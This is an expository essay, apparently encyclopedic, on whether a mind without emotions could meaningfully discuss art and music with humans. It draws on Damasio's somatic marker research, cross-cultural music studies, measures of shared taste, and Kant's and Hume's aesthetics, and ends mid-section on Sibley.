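# Whether humans and an intelligence without emotions could talk meaningfully about art and music

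## What is a non-emotional intelligence, and what counts as communicating with one?

A non-emotional intelligence is a mind that reasons and pursues goals but feels nothing, so none of its states is ever pleasant or unpleasant. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of desire, beauty and moral status. It also has some practical interest now that machines can talk fluently about art. One question is whether such a mind and a human could talk meaningfully about art and music.

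Suppose a woman comes out of a concert and says that the slow movement of Schubert's String Quintet is heartbreaking. Her companion, which has never felt anything, agrees. It says that the three middle instruments hold a melody so slow that it barely moves, while the second cello plucks quietly underneath. Then a violent middle section breaks in, it says, before the opening music returns with restless runs around it. She nods, because that is exactly what moved her. Whether the two have understood each other depends partly on what the companion lacks and partly on what "understood" means.

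### Some terms

Affect is any state that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as a toothache, the pleasure of warm water, or grief. An emotion is a narrower kind of affect, an episode directed at something, such as fear of a dog or joy at a piece of news. Psychologists place affective states on two scales. Valence is how positive or negative a state or stimulus is, and arousal is how activated or calm a state is. Terror and boredom are both negative, but terror is much higher in arousal. Interoception is the sensing of one's own body from within, such as feeling a heartbeat or a tight stomach. The woman felt the lump in her throat through interoception, and William James argued in the 1880s that an emotion is the perception of such bodily changes.

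Her remark about the Schubert is an aesthetic judgement, meaning a verdict on the music itself rather than a report that most people find it sad. Such judgements often rely on thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a tune sentimental, for example, is describing it as aiming for easy feeling and also criticizing it for that.

### Three versions of the companion

The companion might have pleasure and displeasure but no emotions. It likes the Schubert, roughly as people like warm bread, and would choose to hear it again. But it has nothing resembling grief, so it doesn't understand why the woman would use a word for an injury to describe something enjoyable. They can still start a conversation from the fact that they both like the piece.

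In the strict sense, a non-emotional intelligence lacks liking as well as emotion. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers calls a conscious being like this a philosophical Vulcan, after the Star Trek aliens, although they have feelings and suppress them. A philosophical Vulcan sees, hears, thinks and acts without pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, so it could hear the cello but not enjoy it. A machine with no experience at all would also be a non-emotional intelligence, but it would not experience the sound. Either could know a great deal about affect without feeling any. Chalmers knows of no human who is a philosophical Vulcan. One of the nearest cases he cites is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness but has plenty of positive experience.

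The most remote companion has neither affect nor a concept of it. When it hears "heartbreaking", it has no reason to think the word refers to anything but cardiac damage. To understand what kind of remark the woman had made, it would first have to work out from people's behavior that they have states that are good or bad for them. An extraterrestrial might be in this position, but a mind that had learned from human books is very unlikely to be.

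That last point matters for language models, the example most readers will have in mind. Developers train these AI systems to predict how a passage of text continues, usually on a very large body of human writing, and then train them further to act as assistants. The models pick up the human vocabulary of feeling whether or not they feel anything. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the AI company's research, modern training also pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. A model's statement that the Schubert moved it is therefore weak evidence that it felt anything.

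A functional emotion is an internal state that guides behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not the system feels anything. It requires more than the use of emotional words, but researchers disagree about how much more. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, apply the term to patterns of perception and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, set stricter conditions. The state must interpret situations in a context-sensitive way, and it must also reorganise the system's processing, as fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies a person to run. They require neither a body nor conscious feeling, and a group facing a common threat can meet their conditions even though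 its fear is spread over many people. Because researchers disagree about whether language models have functional emotions, a language model is not a safe stand-in for the non-emotional intelligence.

### Can a mind have goals and no affect?

If wanting requires feeling, the whole idea fails, and the companion could not have had any reason to go to the concert. Kant seems to have thought something like this. In a passage from his *Lectures on Metaphysics* that Chalmers quotes, he imagines rational beings without pleasure or displeasure and concludes that "everything would be the same to them". Some philosophers today hold an affective theory of desire, according to which nobody desires a thing without feeling some satisfaction at getting it, or at least at the prospect of getting it.

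Chalmers answers that his Vulcans can have the goal of advancing science because they judge it important, and that this judgement moves them to act. People do many mundane things without pleasure. He also appeals to neuroscience, where researchers distinguish "wanting" from "liking", assign them to different brain systems and argue that each can occur without the other. This evidence supports him only in part, because the brains studied have both systems, so it doesn't show that a creature could want things without ever having liked anything.

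A harder objection comes from Declan Smithies, who argues that without affect nobody has a justifying reason to do anything. Smithies uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and wants neither the news nor the music. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan, unlike the radio man, believes its ends are worth pursuing. Smithies then asks what justifies that belief. Chalmers answers that mathematical beliefs face the same regress, and that the familiar ways of stopping it there, such as appealing to foundational beliefs or to coherence with other beliefs, are available here too.

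The conversation about Schubert can start before the dispute about reasons is settled. A chess program pursues checkmate, so pursuing goals, in a thin sense, does not require affect. Whether anything matters to a mind without affect remains in doubt. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being could be autonomous without being a subject of welfare, meaning that nothing would be good or bad for it. This doubt is much more relevant to music than to chess. A mind might judge the quintet important without the quintet mattering to it, and still describe it in the same words as a mind to which it does matter.

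### Damasio's patients

Perhaps a mind without emotions is conceivable but would reason badly. The best-known argument for this comes from a neurology paper, Damasio's *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996). It describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. They had normal IQ, memory, language and logic, and still knew the social rules. Yet they could not plan a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money. They also showed less emotion than their situations called for. Damasio proposed that this loss of emotion caused their bad decisions.

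In Damasio's account, experience links a type of situation with the bodily state that went with it. When that type of situation recurs, the ventromedial region re-creates the state, either in the body itself or, through a shortcut he calls the "as if" loop, in the brain's map of the body. The re-created state marks options as good or bad, which eliminates most of them before the person begins to weigh the rest carefully. Without these markers, all the options look about equal, and the person has to reason through each one, slowly and with many errors. In one test, Damasio's group measured skin conductance, a sign of slight sweating. The patients reacted normally to loud noises but did not react to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe.

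The other main test was the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B but only $250 for every ten from C or D. Ten cards from A or B therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250. About halfway through, the 44 healthy players had settled on the good decks. The six patients kept drawing mostly from the bad ones and lost their whole $2,000. In a later version, healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, though they sweated normally after losing money.

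Critics have attacked nearly every step from these results to the hypothesis. Damasio's group had reported that healthy players choose well before they know why. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 players much more detailed questions during the game and found that they reported the best decks more reliably than they chose them. If players already know which decks are best, unconscious guidance isn't needed to explain their choices. Damasio's group replied that the hypothesis is that emotion helps people decide, consciously or not. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, regard this as something of a retreat that makes the theory hard to tell apart from its rivals.

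Their review also covers people whose bodies send less feedback to the brain, which ought to weaken the markers. Patients with spinal cord damage at the neck did as well as healthy players. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, which abolishes many automatic bodily responses, did better than healthy players. Defenders of the theory can appeal to the "as if" loop or to the remaining bodily channels, but Dunn and colleagues complain that this makes it close to impossible to refute. They also describe a simpler explanation, which is that the bad decks pay well at the start, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the opening cards to remove that early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage performed as well as everyone else.

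Sweating was only weakly related to success at the task. Across 15 studies of healthy people, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, found a correlation of .22 between anticipatory skin conductance and success, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. They suspected that the true correlation was smaller, because studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

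Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, tested a man with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain on a different betting game. He won £114, more than any other participant, while healthy players averaged about £14. His bets followed the odds more closely than theirs did and depended less on his previous bet. Yet he may need over half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. He also has temper outbursts that last up to an hour, so he is not a philosophical Vulcan. Neither were Damasio's patients, who still sweated when they lost. These people have feelings, but the link between situations and their feelings is damaged.

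Even if Damasio is right about humans, his result need not apply to minds of another design. Markers help a reasoner that has little time and cannot keep a tally of every outcome, so they are less useful to one that can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a reworded Iowa task to five language models and 120 people, and all five models outperformed the people. The dispute over whether language models have functional emotions makes this slightly less clear as evidence about minds without affect. A clearer case is a simple rule that the researchers used as a benchmark, which has no feelings and performs near the optimum. It keeps a running average for each deck, usually picks the deck with the highest average, and occasionally picks at random in case it has missed a better one. On Damasio's decks,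 the averages would settle near minus $25 a card for A and B and plus $25 for C and D.

A card game with four options and a running score is much simpler than a restaurant menu, let alone the choices in a whole life. In the open world, a non-emotional intelligence would need some way to narrow its options, perhaps a store of rough value estimates. On a generous definition, that store might count as a functional emotion, though the intelligence would not have to feel it. Damasio allowed that markers can work without anyone feeling them.

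### Prediction, inference and appreciation

The word "understand" covers at least three achievements, and the conversation about Schubert can succeed at one of them and fail at another.

Prediction, which means forecasting how people will respond to a work, is the least demanding. A researcher could test the companion by playing it a slow movement that nobody has reviewed, asking what share of an audience will call it heartbreaking, and comparing its answer with the audience's actual responses. Given enough data, even a companion with no concept of affect could pass by matching speed, key and loudness to past reactions.

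Inference means applying an aesthetic word correctly to new cases and giving relevant reasons. For example, the woman could ask the companion whether the Schubert would still be heartbreaking at double speed or without its violent middle section, and whether a film score with the same slow strings is heartbreaking or only sentimental. The companion passes if it handles such cases without existing opinions to copy, and if she accepts its reasons as relevant even where she disagrees. It may also hold that most listeners will be wrong to call the film score heartbreaking. Its remarks after the concert look like inference, but a companion that had memorised a programme note could have made all of them, so only new cases would show whether it can infer.

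Appreciation requires a response of one's own to the work, for reasons the other party would recognise. Here the test is whether the slow melody and the broken calm affect the companion beyond giving it things to say. One could have the woman point out a detail it had missed and see whether its response changes along with its description, or see whether it returns to the piece when it has nothing else to gain. Neither check is decisive, since a philosophical Vulcan might return to the quintet only because it judges the quintet important. Whether such a judgement could count as appreciation is contested, and Kant, who tied beauty to pleasure, would have said no. The companion with pleasure but no emotions is an awkward case because it likes the music, possibly for the very features the woman names, but has no counterpart to the grief in her response.

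Someone can also appreciate music deeply but be hopeless at guessing what anyone else will make of it, as may happen with a devotee of an unpopular composer.

This is why "could they communicate?" has no single answer. One person says yes because the companion can predict which pieces will make an audience cry, while another says no because the companion itself never cries. They agree on the facts, so more evidence about the companion would not settle their disagreement until they said which grade they meant. Which grade is worth asking for depends on the purpose of the conversation. A concert manager deciding what to programme can do very well with prediction. A student who wants to learn why one slow movement works and another is merely sentimental needs inference, and has no obvious reason to care what the teacher feels. The woman outside the hall may have wanted somebody to share the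 evening with, in which case a correct account of the second cello part would not have been enough.

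## How far do humans agree about art and music?

A human companion might not have agreed with the woman at the concert either. Plenty of people with ordinary feelings would call the Schubert pretty, or too long. Any test of a non-emotional intelligence therefore needs a human baseline, because it would be unfair to expect a machine to agree with people more than they agree with one another.

### Shared taste and private taste

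Suppose three people rate three songs from 1 to 7, and give exactly the same ratings again a week later.

| | Lullaby | March | Tango | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Omar | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The averages along the bottom reflect shared taste: as a group, the three like the lullaby best and the tango least. The averages on the right show that Ruth is generous with her marks and Lena is not. Together, these averages give a guess for every rating. Ruth's average and the lullaby's average are each one point above the overall average of 4, so the guess for Ruth's rating of the lullaby is 6. She gave it 7. The extra point is private taste, because neither the song's general appeal nor Ruth's generosity explains it. Her other gaps are +1 for the march and −2 for the tango. Omar's gaps are +1, −2 and +1, and Lena's are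 −2, +1 and +1.

Researchers compare private and shared taste by averaging the squared gaps for each. The squares of the nine private gaps add up to 18, so their average is 2. The songs' own averages lie 1, 0 and 1 points from the overall average, so their average square is 2/3, or about 0.67. Private taste therefore makes up 2 / (2 + 0.67), or 75 per cent, of the total, a ratio called the beholder index. A broader version of the index also counts differences in how generously people rate as private taste. Their average square is also 0.67, so this version gives (2 + 0.67) / (2 + 0.67 + 0.67), or 80 per cent. It isn't obvious which version is better, since Lena's low ratings could reflect a dislike of music or just a habit of giving low numbers.

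The second round of ratings helps detect noise. If Ruth had given the tango 2 one week and 6 the next, some of her gap would be due to mood or carelessness rather than taste. Three people are also far too few in practice, because a song could look generally popular just by happening to suit those three. Real studies use more raters and a statistical model that accounts for this kind of chance.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues used this method on 95 young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. Among the women who went by their own taste, the index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces, or 0.79 and 0.44 in the broader version. Their taste in paintings was private but not random. On average, a woman's ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71 with her own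 ratings a week later and at only about 0.2 with another woman's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

About half of the women had to ignore their own taste and instead predict how people in general would rate each picture. For faces, the average prediction matched the average liking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. For the paintings, the correlation was 0.64. So people with a full set of human feelings are only fair predictors of what others will like in abstract art, even after averaging reduces their individual errors.

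Average ratings can be a misleading standard for judging a machine because they are much more consistent than individual ratings. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of how beautiful people find a standard set of images, the average ratings of two random halves of the participants correlate at 0.976, but one participant's ratings correlate with another's at only about 0.40. Suppose a machine has no taste and simply reports the average. If two people's ratings correlate at *r*, each person's ratings will correlate with the average of a very large group at about the square root of *r*. For the Viennese women and the paintings, that is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, so the machine would agree with each woman more than twice as closely as the women agree with each other. It would therefore not be surprising if people differed more from one another than from a machine.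 A fairer test compares how well the machine matches the group average with how well a single person matches everyone else's average.

### Faces and landscapes, buildings and paintings

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues made that single-person comparison in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (2018), with different groups of people rating faces, natural landscapes, the outsides of buildings, interiors and artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019) gives the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. A review of the field, *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022), puts agreement in the same study at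 66, 29, 12 and 8 per cent respectively. Those lower figures are about what one would expect from comparing individuals with each other instead of with an average.

In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and buildings. They again agreed more about the landscapes, although each person's own ratings were equally consistent for both. The pattern also held when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image they liked on the screen. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), a press statement about the research, goes too far in claiming that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, because a correlation of 0.31 is low but still positive.

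Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about paintings and buildings because faces and landscapes affect everyone's daily decisions in similar ways. This is a guess, and people could also share a taste because they have seen similar things. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024), a twin study, points to the importance of experience. In that study, the typicality of a person's taste in abstract images seemed to depend entirely on environment, including the environment that twins share.

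The contrast between nature and art also appears in films. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) used measurable image features to predict, moment by moment, how beautiful viewers would find two films. The predictions carried over from some viewers to others, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made of oil paintings, than for the documentary *Home*.

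The nearest equivalent for music is *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), which found that private taste made up 61 per cent of stable taste for both lullaby and operatic singing, and 74 per cent for pop. Participants judged voices rather than compositions, so the figures may not hold for a string quintet.

### What songs are for

People who live in the same city have heard much the same music, so researchers have had to compare societies to find out what humans in general share.

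In *Universality and diversity in human song*, Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) searched written accounts of 315 societies and found music in all of them, though for six they had to go outside their main database. They then analysed 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies around the world. The occasions for singing differed mainly in how formal, lively and religious they were. On each scale, the variation within a typical society was about six times the variation between societies.

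They also tested 20 ideas about what people use song for by checking whether a behaviour appeared more often in passages about song than in other passages from the same documents. Two ways of counting both supported 14 of them, including links with dance, infant care, healing and mourning. This is strong evidence that people sing on similar occasions, but it doesn't show that they would enjoy each other's songs.

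The sounds themselves carry some of this information. Mehr and colleagues collected 118 recordings of dance songs, lullabies, healing songs and love songs from 86 societies, and 29,357 visitors to a website guessed which kind they were hearing. They were right 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They did best on dance songs, at 54.4 per cent, and barely better than chance on love songs, at 26.2 per cent. Musical training made almost no difference. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* (Bertolo, Snarskis and colleagues, 2025) has since enlarged the collection.

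Computer programs could do the same task. One that used musicians' annotations and transcriptions of the songs got 50.8 per cent right, better than the human listeners. That program relied partly on human hearing, but one that used only automatic measurements of the sound did about as well as people. Those measurements could pick up accompanying instruments as well as the singing. Lullabies tend to be slower than dance songs and to have weaker accents, and a program can learn these differences without any experience of caring for a baby.

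### Emotion in unfamiliar music

Recognising that a song is for dancing is different from hearing it as happy. In *Universal recognition of three basic emotions in music*, Fritz, Jentschke and colleagues (2009) tested whether the Mafa, a people of northern Cameroon, could recognise emotions in Western music. They accepted only Mafa who had never listened to a radio, been to a church or lived near one, since radios and churches are the main ways Western music arrives. According to HealthDay's news report on the study, *Emotional Content of Western Music Universally Recognized*, 21 Mafa and 20 Westerners heard computer-generated piano pieces lasting 9 to 15 seconds and matched each one to a photograph of a happy, sad or frightened face.

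Both groups scored well above chance. The Westerners were more accurate, correctly identifying about 99 per cent of happy pieces and 93 per cent of sad ones. Both groups tended to hear faster pieces as happy and slower ones as fearful.

Fritz and colleagues describe two ways listeners might recognise emotion in music. They might use cues such as tempo and loudness, or the music might make them feel slightly happy or sad, so that they recognise the emotion from their own state. The experiment could not show how much the Mafa relied on their own feelings. This matters a lot here because a non-emotional intelligence could use the cues but could not feel the emotion. Fritz and colleagues also warn against calling music a universal language of emotion. The Mafa's own flute music belongs to particular rituals and does not seem to express a comparable range of emotions.

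People from different cultures agree much less about music once the question goes beyond basic emotions. *From Understanding to Appreciating Music Cross-Culturally* (Fritz, Schmude and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which 25 Mafa and 20 Germans heard 33 short Western pieces and chose which of three nouns fitted each piece best. On average, the Mafa picked the intended noun no more often than chance, but their answers were not random, because they favoured the same noun as each other on 26 of the 33 pieces. Some of their choices, such as "bull", probably came from their own rituals. Translation may explain part of the difference between the groups, since a noun can have different associations in Mafa and German.

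Researchers still disagree about how well listeners recognise emotion in music from other cultures. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* (2018) concludes that music and the voice share cues that convey at least arousal and valence, but that the evidence for separate emotions is only partial. It notes that most Japanese listeners failed to recognise sadness even in Japanese music. *Expressing emotions through music* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing meta-analyses in which accuracy exceeded 70 per cent for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and tenderness. Some of the disagreement may come from the short lists of answers in these experiments, because a listener who can tell only that a piece is lively and pleasant can still pick the happy face out of three.

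### Chords and rhythms

Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes smooth or settled (consonant) and others harsh or tense (dissonant). Two important properties of the sound are roughness, the fluttering that occurs when frequencies lie too close together, and harmonicity, how closely the notes fit the pattern of overtones in a single tone.

In 2016 Josh McDermott and colleagues asked the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, to rate the pleasantness of chords. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* (2019) reports that they rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. They could hear the difference. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that they could perceive harmonicity and disliked roughness, as Westerners do, but had no preference for harmonicity.

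Other researchers have questioned how far this result generalises, but it has held up in a further test. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (2020), about 30 Tsimane' and a similar number of people in Boston rated synthetic and sung notes. The Bostonians clearly preferred consonance, while the researchers detected no preference among the Tsimane'. Yet the two groups were similar in which pairs of notes they tended to hear as a single sound.

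Against this, *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences* (2024) describes evidence that Western infants look longer when they hear consonant sounds, which may be an early form of the preference. But Fritz and colleagues observe that a fetus can hear music in the last three months of pregnancy, so even a newborn has had some exposure. *Harmonic organisation conveys both universal and culture-specific cues for emotional expression* (2021) notes that children also have to learn the Western link between major keys and happiness before they can use it to recognise emotion.

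In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) measured both the shared and the learned parts of how people hear rhythm, using 39 groups in 15 countries. Each person heard a repeating two-second cycle of three clicks with random gaps and tapped along. The computer then played that person's taps back as the next rhythm, and repeated this for five rounds. People's small errors pull the rhythm towards what they expect to hear, so the final version reveals that expectation.

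In every group, the rhythms drifted towards gaps in small whole-number ratios. Three equal gaps (1:1:1) and two short gaps with one twice as long (1:1:2) were common everywhere. Other rhythms depended on local music. The ratio 2:2:3 was strong among traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana, who play it, and 3:3:2 was strongest among dancers from a village in Mali. Drummers in Mali produced rhythms that drifted towards 7:2:3, which they recognised as the rhythm of a local dance called Maraka.

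University students and online participants around the world resembled Americans and one another more than other groups did. Many studies in this field rely on these participants, so they probably make humans look more alike than they are.

Humans widely share some uses of song, a tendency towards simple rhythms, and some cues to how lively or pleasant a piece is. They learn from the people around them which chords sound right and what a piece brings to mind. Whether they like a particular abstract painting or pop singer depends mostly on individual taste.

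### A shared body

Cultures may agree about music only because everyone in these studies had a similar body, with human ears, a heartbeat and a voice that changes with excitement. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about a mind without a body. Some findings support this objection. Emotional music shares cues with emotional voices, and *Expressing emotions through music* reports that the bodily feelings that go with different musical emotions are consistent across cultures.

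Much of the agreement may well come from the body, but a mind without one could still discover the pattern. The programs that sorted songs had no bodies and did at least as well as people, though they needed labelled examples. The Mafa, who had never heard Western music, could tell a happy piece from a fearful one without such examples. An extraterrestrial that received a recording of the same piece but knew nothing about people would have no reason to connect speed with happiness rather than grief. A machine that has learned from human records is in almost the opposite position to the Mafa, because it has encountered an enormous amount of Western music and commentary but has no body to compare it with.

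A shared body also produces less agreement than the objection suggests. The women in Vienna were close in age and mostly studied the same subject, yet about three-quarters of their taste in abstract paintings was individual rather than shared. A machine's disagreement with someone about a painting is therefore not by itself evidence that it lacks feelings. The Tsimane' and the Bostonians have the same kind of ears and hear some of the same differences between chords, but only the Bostonians prefer the consonant ones. A Tsimane' listener could learn to predict Bostonians' ratings very well without coming to share their preference. The companion at the concert may be doing something similar, although the Tsimane' listener has other music to enjoy.

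## Must you feel something to judge that a thing is beautiful?

Kant would have denied that the companion was judging anything to be beautiful, however well it predicted human ratings. In *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1914), J. H. Bernard's translation of his 1790 book, he says that animals can find things such as food or warmth pleasant. Every rational being can recognise that something is good, because that takes only reason and an idea of what the thing ought to be. Beauty "only concerns men, i.e. animal, but still rational, beings". This excludes dogs, which lack reason, and spirits, which for Kant are beings of pure reason and not animals.

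The philosophical Vulcan can hear the cello, so it is not quite one of Kant's spirits. But it takes no pleasure in what it hears, and Kant's argument depends on pleasure.

### Kant's argument

Kant starts from the claim that judgements of beauty rest on a feeling. On his view, an architect who sees that a building is regular and suits its purpose, but doesn't enjoy the sight of it, has learned something about the building but has not found it beautiful. This is close to a definition, and anyone who thinks of beauty as a property like symmetry will reject it. Kant's main defence is that nothing other than a feeling could be the basis for a judgement of beauty.

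The pleasure also has to be disinterested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that such pleasure neither depends on a desire for the object nor produces one. Kant imagines someone asking him whether a palace is beautiful. He could reply that he dislikes things built to be stared at, that rulers should not waste the people's labour on palaces, or that on a desert island he wouldn't bother to wish for one if he had a comfortable hut. None of these replies answers the question, which is whether merely looking at the palace pleases him.

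Kant infers from this that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree. Because his pleasure doesn't depend on private wants, he can find no private reason for it and must suppose that it comes from something everyone shares. Kant thinks ordinary speech reflects this. A man who calls Canary wine pleasant will accept the correction "pleasant to me", but it would be laughable to defend a poem as "beautiful for me".

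The inference is weak, because someone can enjoy a thing without wanting anything from it, and others may still not share the pleasure. The women in Vienna had nothing to gain from the abstract paintings they rated, yet their tastes were mostly individual. Kant's partial answer is that other people ought to agree even if they don't. No survey could refute that claim, but he still has to explain why they ought to agree.

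Kant thinks nobody can prove that a thing is beautiful. If a man dislikes a poem, "a hundred voices all highly praising it" will not make him like it. If the poet cites famous critics and their rules, the man will sooner conclude that the rules are wrong than change his mind. Kant compares him to a diner who is told that a dish contains only things he likes but still insists on tasting it. The nearest thing to a rule is a generalisation such as "roses in general are beautiful", which Kant counts as a logical judgement based on aesthetic ones. An intelligence without emotions could reach that generalisation by collecting reports about roses, but only if others had already found individual roses beautiful.

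Kant starts from ordinary perception to explain why a person who calls something beautiful demands that everyone agree. When a person recognises a tree, imagination combines sensations into a single image, and understanding brings the image under the concept "tree". With a beautiful thing, the two powers fit together just as well, but no concept settles what the thing counts as, so they keep stimulating each other in what Kant calls free play. Everybody who can know anything must have both powers and be able to bring them into agreement, so everybody should be able to feel the same harmony. Kant calls this shared capacity for feeling a common sense, by which he does not mean practical good sense. He leaves open whether people already have it or still have to acquire it.

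Kant argues that we can become aware of the harmony between imagination and understanding only through sensation. Noticing it intellectually would require a concept, and no concept governs their free play. On this view, a philosophical Vulcan's imagination and understanding might be in perfect harmony without the Vulcan being able to tell.

Engineers might be able to build a system that measures how well its own processes fit together, whatever it is processing, and that keeps attending to anything that produces a good fit. This resembles Kant's account of pleasure as the awareness that a representation tends to keep the mind in its present state. He says that people linger over beautiful things because contemplating them renews itself. If a state of good fit were good for the system, the system would have affect after all. If not, Kant would presumably say that it measured the harmony without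 feeling it. The example casts doubt on his claim that only feeling could detect the harmony, but a defender of Kant can still deny that detecting it amounts to finding something beautiful.

### Pleasure without emotion

Kant thinks that judging something beautiful requires pleasure but not emotion. He calls taste "barbaric" if it needs a mixture of charms and emotions. By charm he means sensory appeal, such as the tone of a violin. For him, beauty depends on the drawing in a painting and the composition in music. He defines emotion narrowly, as a pleasure that arises when something briefly checks a person's vital force and then releases it more strongly. He connects it with the sublime, the feeling that vast or powerful things can arouse, and says that it does not belong to beauty at all.

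A companion that feels pleasure but has no emotions might therefore qualify as a judge of beauty, while a philosophical Vulcan would not. The companion's pleasure would have to come from following how the music is put together. If it liked the quintet only as people like warm bread, Kant would say it found the music pleasant, not beautiful. The Schubert is a suitable object for this kind of judgment because Kant counts all music without words as free beauty, which does not depend on an idea of what the thing is supposed to be.

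When the woman at the concert calls the slow movement "heartbreaking", she is describing an emotional effect. If that effect is her reason for admiring it, her verdict is not a pure judgement of taste by Kant's standard. Many listeners would take this as an objection to Kant, since grief is a large part of what they value in late Schubert. His theory better suits his other examples of free beauty, which include seashells and the foliage on wallpaper borders.

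### Hume's critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume had also based beauty on feeling, but he let some people's feelings set a standard for everyone else. He thought nobody really accepts the argument that all tastes are equal because beauty exists only in the mind. A reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In Hume's view, certain qualities are naturally suited to please human beings, and when they fail to, the fault usually lies in the perceiver, as when a fever spoils a man's sense of taste.

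Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy of taste. A good critic also needs practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste.

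According to a recent argument, language models come close to Hume's ideal critic. A model has been trained on more criticism than anyone could read, and it can compare a poem with a vast number of others. It is also neither the poet's friend nor a rival, which fits Hume's wish that critics forget their individual being as far as possible. If the standard of beauty is what good critics agree on, a system trained on their recorded judgements might reproduce it more faithfully than any single critic, even if the system felt nothing. How closely today's models match people's ratings is a separate, empirical question.

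The argument exaggerates the model's freedom from prejudice, since the model learned from prejudiced critics. It also leaves out feeling, which is half of what Hume meant by delicacy. He denies delicacy to anyone whom fine qualities do not affect "with a sensible delight or uneasiness". A chemical sensor could have detected the iron in the wine, but its reading could not have shown that iron makes wine worse unless somebody had disliked the taste. The key likewise proves that the kinsmen detected something real, but not that they were right to dislike it.

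A system calibrated to critics could make judgements as well as report them. Suppose a machine forecasts how Hume's good critics would receive new sonatas, and is nearly always right. If it only followed current reviews, it would be reporting a fashion, but it could also assess the reviewers. Hume says that whether a given critic is experienced or prejudiced is a question of fact, so the machine could identify the reviewers who are friends of the composer, discount their opinions, and conclude that a widely praised sonata is poor. It would then be disagreeing with most living critics and giving relevant reasons, which is inference rather than just prediction. If Hume is right about the standard, its conclusion could also be true.

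The machine's judgment that a piece is beautiful would still be a conclusion about what other beings would feel. This matters when music changes, because Hume held that the rules of art are only general observations about what has pleased people. When a composer invents a new style, the critics' delight or boredom is new evidence about what pleases, and it may lead them to revise the rules. The machine can extrapolate from older styles, but its own encounter with the piece adds nothing to that evidence. If all the critics were such machines, there would be no feelings to predict. So on Hume's theory, nothing can count as beautiful unless somebody feels something, though the judge need not be the one who feels it.

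Hume also admits that some questions of taste have no standard. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. Hume says people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, because of a similarity of temperament. A machine could predict which Roman poet a young man will like, but it would have no favourite of its own unless its training had given it something like a temperament.

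### Can rules replace taste?

If critics could turn their experience into rules, a mind without feelings could apply them. The British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no such rules exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) explains his view that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic ones, but that no law guarantees that something with a given set of non-aesthetic qualities will have a particular aesthetic quality.

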